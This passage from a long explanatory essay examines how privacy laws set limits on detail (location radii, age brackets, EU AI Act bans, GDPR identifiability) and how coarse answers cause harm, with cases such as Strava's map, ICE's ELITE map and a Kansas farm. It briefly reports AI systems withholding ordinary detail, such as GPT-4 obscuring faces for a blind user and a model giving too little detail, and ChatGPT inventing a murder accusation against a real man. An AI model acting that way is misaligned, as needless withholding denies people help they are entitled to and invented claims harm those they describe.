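1,750 ft ≈ 0.533 km     π × 0.533² ≈ 0.89 km²
```

Android's "approximate" setting covers roughly three times as much, so it falls outside both definitions. Rounded coordinates can fall on either side of the line, depending on where the phone is. If an app cuts a phone's coordinates to two decimal places, each cell covers about 0.98 square kilometres in San Francisco and 1.02 in Los Angeles, where lines of longitude are further apart. By area alone, the same app would be handling precise geolocation in San Francisco but not in Los Angeles.

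A much bigger problem is that a fixed distance protects people unequally, as with Android's setting. The next table shows how many people live in California's circle at three population densities, and how large the circle must be to include 20,000 people, roughly HIPAA's minimum.

| Place | People in a 1,850-foot circle | Radius needed for 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 28,000 | 0.48 km (1,560 feet) |
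| A suburb with 1,000 people per km² | 1,000 | 2.5 km |
| Sparsely settled country | 5 | 36 km |

If two people live in each home, the stalker has a 0.07% chance of finding the right one by trying ten doors in the Manhattan circle, but the country circle contains only two or three homes, so he can try them all. The Record's *Virginia enacts ban on precise geolocation data sales* describes the 1,750-foot radius as large enough to keep data brokers from pinpointing where people live, which is true in a city but not on a ranch.

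Companies and courts can check a fixed distance by measuring it, whereas a population rule needs an up-to-date map. Residents also aren't always the right people to count. An office district may have few residents but thousands of workers at noon, and a hiker in a desert is alone regardless of the census count. Still, HIPAA's rule has used census figures for years, and a law could require both a minimum distance and a minimum population.

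The definitions also apply to each location separately. Suppose a broker has a year of someone's movements and blurs every point to two square kilometres. No single point counts as precise geolocation, but the whole list may match only one person. Other parts of a state's privacy law may still cover the list as ordinary personal data.

### Bans on selling location

The definition became more important in 2026, because more states began to ban the sale of data that meets it. Maryland already had a ban, and Oregon's took effect on 1 January. Virginia, which had relied on consent, unanimously passed a ban that took effect on 1 July. Consumer Reports' *Virginia’s new law will ban the sale of precise consumer location data* listed California, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Vermont as considering bans that year.

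Virginia's ban on selling precise geolocation data doesn't cover imprecise or aggregated locations, according to Proskauer's *Virginia Expands VCDPA with Ban on Sale of Precise Consumer Geolocation Data* (2026). A broker can comply by blurring every position to a radius of 1,800 feet, but in much of the state's countryside that area contains only a handful of homes.

Virginia also defines a "sale" as an exchange for money, so an app that gives an advertising firm precise locations in return for free software may not be selling them. Maryland and Oregon define the word more broadly, according to Regulatory Oversight. Under any of these definitions, a company that keeps the data and only uses it itself hasn't sold it.

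### Age brackets

California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025, specifies how precisely operating systems report a user's age to apps. From 1 January 2027, a phone or computer's operating system has to ask whoever sets up an account for the user's age or date of birth. It then tells apps only which of four brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or 18 and over. Apple's and Google's age bands, described in the previous section, work similarly.

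These brackets lose very little useful information, because they change at the ages where companies' duties change. US federal law has special rules for online services that collect data from children under 13. According to Proskauer, Oregon's 2025 law bans the sale of personal data about anyone a company knows to be under 16. An app that has to treat everyone aged 13 to 15 alike doesn't need their birthdates. AB 1043 also treats a developer who receives a bracket as knowing the user's age range, so the developer can't use the vagueness of the signal to claim ignorance.

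The law limits what apps receive but doesn't require proof of the user's age. Texas passed a law in 2025 that uses the same four age brackets but requires app stores to verify ages, which can mean collecting identity documents. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect.

### Sorting people by their faces and voices

The EU's AI Act contains two bans that depend on whether a system's output is about an individual. The first, in Article 5(1)(g), covers systems that "categorise individually natural persons" from biometric data, such as their faces, voices or way of walking, to work out their race, their politics, their religion or philosophical convictions, whether they belong to a trade union, or their sexual orientation or sex life. The ban has applied since February 2025.

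The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain the word "individually". The ban doesn't apply if software categorises a whole group without looking at the individuals in it. But under the guidelines, software that measures a crowd's demographics from people's faces does categorise individuals. Suppose a museum wants to know the ethnic mix of its visitors, and its camera system labels each face, adds up the labels, deletes them and reports only the totals. The system has still categorised each visitor, so the museum can't use aggregation as a defence. The museum could count visitors by age or gender without breaking this ban, because neither trait is on the list.

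The guidelines make a similar distinction about emotions. Software that measures the general noise and mood at a stadium infers nothing about any particular person, whereas software that looks for angry faces does. (The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so the stadium could normally use either.)

Making a category broader doesn't avoid the ban. Software that labels people "religious" or "not religious" from their faces still infers their beliefs, even though it doesn't name the religion. But changing the category can avoid the ban. Under the guidelines, a system claiming to deduce race from a voice is prohibited, while one that sorts people by skin or eye colour is not. A list of people's skin colours could be very useful to someone who wants to discriminate by race, so this exception seems hard to justify as protection.

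The ban also leaves out most of the inferences in this field. Clothes, accessories and social media activity aren't biometric data, so the ban would not cover software that infers someone's religion from a headscarf or a cross, or a model that infers a Reddit user's politics from their comments. Health isn't on the ban's list of traits.

### Predicting crimes

The second ban, in Article 5(1)(d), covers software that relies solely on profiling or on a person's personality traits and characteristics to predict whether they will commit a crime. The Commission gives the example of police who predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban is based on the idea that people should be judged on what they do rather than on what others like them have done.

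Predictions about places fall outside the ban. Police can use software to score each district for burglary risk and send more patrols to the districts with the highest scores. However, if they add a district's score to a resident's profile and use it to predict that resident's behaviour, the prediction is now about a person and the ban can apply. A profile of a typical offender also falls outside the ban until someone applies it to a particular person.

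The Commission's discussion of place-based prediction sets no minimum size for a place. A forecast for one block of flats seems to count as place-based, even though police who act on it may be dealing with only 20 households. Under the British guidance on survey tables, an area that small would be far too detailed to publish.

Police can also stay outside the ban by adding evidence about the person. If officers already have verifiable facts linking a suspect to a crime, software may support their assessment. Any other factor they add has to be "real, substantial and meaningful". Companies have more freedom than police, and a shop that profiles customers to protect itself against losses is normally outside the ban, even if some of those losses would involve crimes.

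Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that a system that falls outside the ban will count as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. That is right for tools that support an assessment of a suspect. But the high-risk category the Commission points to, like the ban, concerns the risk that a person will offend, so software that only scores districts probably falls outside both.

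The high-risk duties matter because permitted tools can be unreliable. The Dutch probation service used software called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The duties are taking longer than planned to settle. Legance's *What’s at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to change when the duties start to apply.

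The European Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding and leaves the final interpretation of the law to the Court of Justice of the EU, which could read "individually" more broadly or narrowly than the Commission does.

### Sensitive traits revealed indirectly

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives special protection to data that reveals traits such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Organisations may not process it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice also applies this rule to vaguer statements if people could deduce such a trait from them.

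The leading case, C-184/20, began in Lithuania, where heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests and an ethics commission published part of each declaration online. One director refused to file his. The form required the name of his spouse or partner, but not his sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court ruled that publishing a partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the name gets the same protection as an explicit statement of it. Replacing the name with "husband" or "wife" would have made the entry much less specific, but could still have revealed the person's sexual orientation.

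The rule can also cover uncertain inferences. In C-21/23, a 2024 case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, the Court held that the order details were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. It was enough that the medicines were probably for the customer. A chatbot that says a colleague "may be diabetic" is therefore unlikely to avoid the rule by hedging. An assistant that asks a hotel for a mini-fridge for the user's medication could also fall under it, because the request implies an illness.

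It is hard to decide how far the rule should extend. A first name can suggest a religion, a postcode can suggest an ethnic group, and a photo taken outside a clinic can suggest an illness. If the rule covers every such hint, organisations would need an exception for a huge amount of ordinary data and would probably ignore the rule in practice. But if hints are excluded, anyone can get around the rule by recording a partner's name or a medicine instead of the trait. The Court has chosen the broader reading, which fits the evidence on attribute inference better.

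### Identifiable people

The GDPR applies only to *personal data*, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It sets no minimum group size. According to the regulation's introductory text, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology.

Unlike a fixed numerical threshold, this test adapts to circumstances. A location accurate to one square kilometre could be anonymous in Manhattan but identify someone in open country, and the GDPR can treat the two differently. The test's result can also change with technology. Posts that nobody could reasonably have traced to their writer in 2020 may now be personal data, because AI agents like the one Lermen and colleagues built can trace anonymous writers cheaply.

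The drawback is that an organisation can't be sure in advance where the line is. A hospital in Ohio can follow the Safe Harbor list and know that it has complied, but a hospital in Porto that publishes the same table has to predict what its readers know and what their software can do.

Whether data counts as personal also depends on who holds it. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on comments that an EU banking authority, the Single Resolution Board, had collected from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. The Board passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name. The Court held that such *pseudonymised* data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it, because a recipient may have no realistic way of finding out who wrote each comment. It was still personal data for the Board, which could match the codes to the names.

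### Proposals to change the definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed going further with the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, it would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that data would then not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual.

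Supporters could argue that this only writes the Court's ruling into law and spares organisations from obligations about people they can't identify. The EU's data protection authorities disagreed. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". It would also make chains of companies harder to supervise, because one firm could treat a file as anonymous and pass it to another that can identify everyone in it.

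Member states began opposing the new definition in February 2026. A September draft left the current general definition unchanged but treated pseudonymised data as non-personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). On 21 October the Council agreed its negotiating position, which keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable (The Brussels Times, 2026, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Negotiations with the European Parliament can't begin until the Parliament has its own position, so the existing definition remains in force.

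Even the Commission's version might not help a chatbot company much, because the company would find it hard to argue that it has no means of identifying anyone if its model can trace an anonymous writer for a few dollars. The Council's position also includes a separate exception, with added safeguards, that would let companies process some sensitive data while developing and operating AI systems.

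### Which laws apply to a chatbot's answer?

The laws that use exact numbers to separate coarse from fine detail were written for databases, phones and app stores, and mostly don't apply to a chatbot that tells a stranger where a photo was taken.

| Rule | What it mainly controls | Would it cover the answer about the woman's photo? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | Release of medical records | No |
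| Precise-geolocation definitions | Collection, use and sale of location data from devices | Probably not |
| AB 1043 | Age information sent to apps | No |
| AI Act, biometric categories | Inferring listed traits from people's bodies | No, but it could cover an inference about her race or religion from her face |
| AI Act, crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend | No |
| GDPR | Any processing of personal data | Yes, if the company is subject to the GDPR |

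For location, much depends on the word "derived". California's definition requires data derived from a device, and Virginia's requires information derived from technology. Both clearly cover a phone's GPS position. They don't fit well when a chatbot recognises Porto from the tiles in a photo, though a lawyer could argue that a camera is a device and an AI model is technology. The argument for applying them is much stronger if the photo file contains GPS coordinates and the chatbot reads them out.

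Other parts of California's privacy law are broader than its definition of precise geolocation. The law treats inferences that a company uses to build a consumer's profile as personal information, and a 2024 amendment, AB 1008, confirmed that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. However, the law excludes publicly available information, which limits its effect on a chatbot that finds someone's address online.

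The two AI Act bans can cover a model's output, but they depend on the system's purpose. They apply to companies that sell or deploy a system for a banned purpose, and a general chatbot isn't sold to sort people by race. An employer who used one to guess applicants' religion from their photos would be using it for a banned purpose. The stranger would not be, and the Act's duties for people who use AI systems exclude personal, non-professional activity. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that an inference outside these bans may still be unlawful under other rules, such as the GDPR.

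The GDPR also exempts purely personal and household activities, which might cover the stranger's question. But its introductory text says the exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for such activities, so the chatbot's operator can't rely on its user's exemption. If someone could identify the woman from the photo, "she lives in Porto" and "she lives in Portugal" are both personal data. A wrong answer can be personal data too. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, as having murdered two of his sons. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

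In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, which sells a face search engine that identifies strangers in photos, more than €30 million under the GDPR. The authority rejected Clearview's justification that it served its customers' interest in fighting crime.

The GDPR's closest equivalent to a limit on detail is *data minimisation*, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. The traveller needs only the city, while the journalist verifying a photo needs the street. The company would have to justify the level of detail it chose for each purpose, although it usually knows the purpose only from what the user types.

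## When do coarse answers cause harm of their own?

Saying less about a person can cause harm, although rules that limit detail are mostly based on the assumption that it is safer. People who have to make a decision will use whatever information they have, and a vague answer leaves them to judge someone by a group or a neighbourhood.

### Judging people by their group

Suppose an employer has 100 jobs and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Eighty of the applicants from A are qualified, and 20 of those from B are. If an AI tells the employer who is qualified, the employer can hire those 100 people, including the 20 from B. If it reports only each applicant's group, anyone from A looks 80% likely to be qualified and anyone from B only 20% likely, so the employer hires everyone from A and no one from B. This harms both the employer, who hires 20 unqualified people, and the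 20 qualified people from B, who miss out on jobs.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that a wide class of simplified predictions can be improved on both counts at once. In their model, an applicant's true value to the decision-maker depends only on a list of features, so two people with identical features are equally valuable whichever group they belong to. One group is disadvantaged, in the sense that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants is higher at higher values.

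A simple rule uses only some of the applicants' features. It groups applicants who match on those features into a cell, assigns each of them the cell's average value, and admits people from the highest cell down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure *efficiency* by the average true value of the people admitted and *equity* by the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. They show that for any simple rule, another rule does at least as well on both measures however many people are admitted, and better on both for at least one number of places. The proof assumes that some cell contains people of different true value and that no averages are equal by coincidence.

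Numbers make one of their examples easier to follow. A course requires good maths and good writing, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. In A, 900 are good at maths, and 720 of those also write well. In B, 100 are good at maths, and 20 of those also write well. The college has 740 places and chooses at random among applicants it can't tell apart.

| How the college chooses | Admitted students who can do the course | Admitted students from B |
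|---|---|---|
| By maths | 548 | 74 |
| By maths, after first admitting the 20 from B who are good at both | 549 | 79 |
| By maths and group | 592 | 0 |
| By maths and writing | 740 | 20 |

Admitting the 20 strongest applicants from B first improves slightly on the maths-only rule in both columns, as the theorem implies. But it treats applicants differently by group, which the law may forbid. Full detail isn't necessarily fairer on this measure, because choosing by maths and writing cuts B's places from 74 to 20. However, only about 15 of the 74 students from B admitted on maths alone could do the course, so the maths-only rule also turned away about five people from B who could have.

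The row for maths and group illustrates another of their theorems. If the college can see both skills, knowing an applicant's group adds no information. If it can't see writing, group becomes useful, because 80% of applicants from A who are good at maths can also write well, compared with 20% of those from B. A college that cares only about results then has a reason to reject everyone from B. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens whenever a rule that ignores group also lumps together people of different value.

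"Ban-the-box" policies stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks grew after such policies took effect. A common interpretation is that employers who couldn't see an applicant's record guessed it from race.

The theorems concern competition for something people want, such as a job or a loan. They don't justify giving a stalker the woman's address, since she gains nothing from his finding her. The theorems also assume that the decision-maker knows each cell's true average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare their cells to stereotypes, but people who hold stereotypes often exaggerate them, which would make the results worse than those in the table.

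### Group privacy and the Strava map

A statement about a group can harm its members even if nobody can identify them individually. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for research they understood to be about diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. Some of this work risked stigmatising the whole tribe or contradicted its account of its origins. Removing names from the samples would not have prevented either problem. Arizona State University settled the tribe's legal claims in 2010.

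Cases like this led some writers to argue for *group privacy*, the idea that groups have privacy interests of their own. In 2014, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that most people are like sardines. The net is meant for the shoal, so saving one sardine requires protecting the shoal. But it is hard to decide who could exercise such a right. A tribe has a council that could do so, but the people an algorithm has classed as likely to miss a loan payment don't know that they form a group. A group's veto could also block research that many of its members want, such as studies of how smoking affects smokers.

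In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of where its users exercised. The company described the map as an aggregated and anonymised view of over a billion activities, excluding those that users had marked as private, in a statement quoted in Cycling Weekly's *Strava's global heatmap highlights locations of sensitive military bases through personnel's activities*. In January 2018 the conflict analyst Nathan Ruser noticed that the map showed American military bases. Fortune (2018) explained that so many people use trackers in North America and Europe that the map is hard to read by eye there. In a war zone, soldiers and aid workers may be almost the only people wearing them, so their running routes stand out against a dark background.

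Strava later hid paths until several people had recorded activities on them. This group-size threshold protects someone who jogs alone, but it does little to hide the location of a base where 300 soldiers run the same loop, because each extra runner makes the base easier to see.

Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) cautioned that local reports had already revealed most of the supposedly secret sites. An enemy who already knew about a base could still learn from the map where its soldiers ran.

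### Maps for immigration enforcement

Group-level information does more damage when officials use it to decide whom to stop. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed in January 2026 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests people for deportation, was using ELITE, a map made by the software company Palantir. The map marks potential targets with pins and gives a dossier on each person and a confidence score for their current address. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the data comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

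An ICE officer testified that the agency used the map to find places where many such people seemed to live. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes a 404 Media passage in which the officer said that nobody would go to a house with a single pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there. This confidence threshold protects the person at that house. But suppose an apartment complex has 60 pins, each with a 10% chance of being right. If the chances are independent, officers can expect to find six of the 60 people and are 99.8% likely to find at least one. The agency can therefore consider a raid on the whole complex justified even when each inference is too weak to justify visiting one home.

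The raid then affects everyone who lives there. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports testimony in a federal case about operations in late 2025. Officers called one apartment complex "target rich" because several vehicles there had owners with a criminal record or an "immigration nexus". They read out licence plates at random for a colleague to check. In Woodburn, they followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. On 27 February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai restricted warrantless arrests in Oregon, writing that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived.

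"Immigration nexus" is a harmfully coarse category. According to the testimony, it could mean any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, so it covered people who had immigrated legally and since become citizens. With a more specific label, such as "naturalised in 2015", officers would have known to leave them alone. One officer also testified that ELITE's leads were generally not accurate.

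*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security describes the tool very differently, classing it as a source of "normalized address data" that isn't supposed to be a main basis for legally significant decisions. That classification keeps it out of the government's "high impact" category, which would require stricter risk management. The paper adds that the public still knows little about the map's accuracy or how agents learn to use it.

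On 2 November 2026 Kasubhai ruled that ICE had violated his February order by continuing to make warrantless arrests. OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026) reports that the government had admitted to 13 arrests without a proper warrant, and that Kasubhai found significantly more. He also found that an officer had lied in an arrest report about knowing a man's immigration status before stopping him. OPB's account mentions licence-plate readers but not ELITE, so the ruling doesn't show how much the map contributed to these later arrests.

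### Forecasting crime by place

Police forces also make predictions about places, which the EU AI Act's ban on predicting crimes does not cover. Amnesty International UK found in 2025 that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive tools. Computer Weekly reports that 32 of these forces used tools that predict where crime will happen, while 11 used tools that focus on individuals.

Forecasts about places can reinforce their own mistakes. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month. After a brief rise in the first, software sends most patrols there. If police discover 40% of crimes where they patrol heavily and 20% elsewhere, they record 40 crimes in the first district and 20 in the second. The software then rates the first district as twice as dangerous and keeps most patrols there. *FairSense* (2025) describes this loop and cites an experiment with data from Oakland, California,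 in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how a forecasting model could lead to over-policing of minority neighbourhoods.

Over-policing can also fall on mostly white neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems using crime data from Baltimore. When one of them, PredPol, used all the crime records, eight of the ten neighbourhoods it over-policed most often were mostly white. For two simpler methods, which estimate how densely past crimes cluster, the figures were two of six and one of four. So the choice of software can change which residents get extra police attention, even though the software makes no predictions about individual residents.

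### The Kansas farm

MaxMind sells a database that estimates the locations of internet addresses. For many addresses, MaxMind knew only that they were somewhere in the United States. That answer would have been harmless, but the database required coordinates, so MaxMind entered a point near the middle of the country, 38.0000, −97.0000. The point was in Joyce Taylor's front yard in Kansas. According to Kashmir Hill's 2016 investigation, quoted in Pixel Envy's *An IP Mapping Glitch Turned a Kansas Farm Into a Digital Hell*, the database had given that location for 14 years, and by then more than 600 million addresses shared it.

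People who looked up a scammer's or thief's IP address treated the point on the map as an exact location. Slashdot's *Internet Mapping Glitch Turned a Random Kansas Farm Into a Digital Hell* lists visits to the farm from FBI agents, tax collectors and ambulances. Strangers searched the barn, and somebody left a broken toilet. People also accused Taylor, who was 82, and her tenants of fraud and identity theft, according to Boing Boing's *A farm in Kansas receives non-stop threats and harassment* (2016).

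MaxMind's information was coarse but correct, and the harmful error came from its format. Coordinates with four decimal places point to a spot about 11 metres across, and readers couldn't tell from them that the real area was the whole country. After Hill contacted the company, it chose new default points in bodies of water. This spared the farm, but the new points were still falsely precise. A better format would have included a radius with every point, so that software could draw a circle covering the country or show no pin at all.

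The same thing could happen with a chatbot's answer. If the chatbot answers "Porto" and another program converts that into a pin at the centre of the city, someone who lives or works at that spot could get the visitors meant for the woman in the photo. The apps that turned approximate locations into exact street addresses made this mistake on a smaller scale.

### Stricter confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold prevents many errors, but it can make the remaining labels more dangerous. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people have depression, and an AI flags anyone whose estimated probability of having it is above a threshold.

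| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who have depression | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged people who don't | 490 | 20 |
| Chance that a flagged person has it | 25% | 80% |
| Chance that an unflagged person has it | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The strict threshold produces 96% fewer false labels and correctly exposes half as many people. But the 80 people it still correctly exposes now carry a label that is right for 80% of the people flagged. Under the loose threshold, each could have cast doubt on the label by pointing out that three-quarters of flagged people don't have depression.

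Whether they are better off depends on who sees the label. An employer who knows how reliable the labels are, and who rejects people only when depression seems more likely than not, would reject no one under the loose threshold and 100 people under the strict one. A more prejudiced employer, who rejects people at a 10% chance of depression, would reject 650 under the loose threshold and 100 under the strict one. Many people treat any label from a computer as a fact, and they would behave like the prejudiced employer. A strict threshold is therefore usually safer, but it can harm people who would not have been rejected on the basis of a less reliable label.

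The AI could also state a probability for each person it flags. That would remove the protection that unreliable labels provide under the loose threshold, because the careful employer could pick out the people with high probabilities.

A threshold may also affect groups unequally. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that people in groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so a system that selects the highest scores will choose too few of them. If depression shows less clearly in older people's writing, for example, a strict threshold would flag fewer of the older people who have it. That protects them from the employer, but a counselling service using the same scores would miss them.

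### What silence reveals

In the depression example, leaving someone unflagged reveals very little about them. Under the strict threshold, it lowers the estimated chance that they have depression from 2% to 1.2%. A system's silence reveals much more when it stays silent mainly in sensitive cases.

Suppose a chatbot names the city for most photos but tries to withhold the location of addiction clinics. Of every 10,000 photos, 100 show a clinic, and it withholds the location of 90 of these. It also withholds the location of 495 of the other 9,900, for various reasons. A user who gets no location can infer a 15% chance that the photo shows a clinic, up from 1%. If the chatbot withheld the location of half of the other photos, the chance would be below 2%, but it would be withholding the location of 4,950 photos that needed no protection.

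People can also undermine an AI's secrecy by disclosing their own information. Suppose four loan applicants have reliability scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and an AI keeps all four secret. The lender assumes that each applicant has the average score, 60. The applicants with 90 and 70 can get better terms by proving their scores, so they do. The lender now assumes that the other two average 40, which gives the applicant with 50 a reason to prove theirs too. The lender then knows that the last applicant's score is 30, even though that applicant disclosed nothing.

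Economists call this process *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed it in 1981. It happens only if people can easily prove what is true of them and the lender knows they can. To prevent it, a rule has to bar the lender from using the scores, even when an applicant offers one.

### Small populations in the 2020 census

Limiting detail in public statistics can deprive small communities of figures they need. The noise the US Census Bureau added in 2020 most affects small places such as villages and small reservations. The National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2023) records a warning that inaccurate local counts can determine whether a school or fire station gets built. News4JAX (2023) reports that figures for tribal areas lose the most accuracy when broken down by race, age and sex, which makes it harder to see how a community is changing.

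Random noise should push as many counts up as down, but the Bureau's later corrections can create a bias. Suppose 60 members of a tribe live on a reservation and none live in 20 nearby areas. The noise leaves the reservation's count at 60, adds 3 to ten of the nearby areas and subtracts 3 from the other ten. A population can't be negative, so the Bureau raises those ten negative counts to zero. The total is now 90. If the Bureau then scales every count down to match the true total of 60, the reservation has 40 people and ten areas have two imaginary residents each.

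An early version of the Bureau's method did have a problem like this. In the National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020), the economist Randall Akee compared the published 2010 figures with a test version that included the new noise. In the test version, the American Indian and Alaska Native populations of nearly all the small reservations were too low, many by only a little. The Bureau changed the method before using it for 2020. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2025) describes the bias in the final figures as small and in the other direction, tending to add people to places like small rural communities.

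The Bureau replies to its critics that federal law requires it to keep responses confidential, and that without stronger protection people could work out who gave them. It also added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census*, which draws on work with the Bureau's staff, adds that the noise is no larger than other errors in the census, such as missing some people and counting others twice. It advises users to combine small areas, so that much of the noise cancels out.

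Combining areas works well for someone studying a city block by block, but it helps a tribe with one small reservation much less, because adding the neighbouring areas would produce a figure about other people. Members of small groups also need the protection most, since Abowd and colleagues' simulated attack revealed most about people who differed from their neighbours. This may be why The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a coalition of American civil rights groups, defends the noise while acknowledging it makes data on small groups and areas less precise.

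Coarsening would harm these groups too. News4JAX reports that the Bureau had also introduced population thresholds that limit how much detail a tribe or an ethnic group gets for an area. The 2026 order that bans noise will probably make such limits more important. For a tribe planning a school, a noisy count of its children with a known margin of error would be more useful than no count.

### Emergencies, accessibility and verification

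In an emergency, a coarse location can be fatal. American rules require the large mobile networks to locate at least 80% of emergency callers to within 50 metres. Suppose an injured hiker sends a chatbot a photo and asks where she is. If a rescue team can search one square kilometre in ten hours, an answer accurate to 50 metres would let it search the whole area in about five minutes. An area of three square kilometres, like that of Android's approximate location setting, could take 30 hours. The hiker is asking about herself, so a precise answer reveals her location to nobody else except the chatbot's operator. A stalker could pretend to be lost, but the app could ask for the phone's GPS reading, which would be harder for him to fake than a story.

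An AI puts blind people at a disadvantage when it withholds details that sighted people can see. In 2023 the New York Times reported that Jonathan Mosen, who is blind, had used an early version of GPT-4 to describe pictures. Its descriptions included what people looked like, until one day it returned a message that a face had been obscured for privacy reasons. A sighted person would have seen the face in the same picture. Microsoft's exception for Seeing AI is one way to avoid this.

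A coarse answer can mislead someone who is checking a claim. Suppose somebody posts a photo of a burning building and says it is a hospital on a particular street in Porto, when it is a warehouse across the city. A chatbot that answers "Porto" is correct, but its answer seems to confirm the false story, whereas naming the street would disprove it. Withholding the street would also protect no one, since nobody lives in the warehouse. Models sometimes give too little detail, as Claude Sonnet 4 often did in Yang and colleagues' test.
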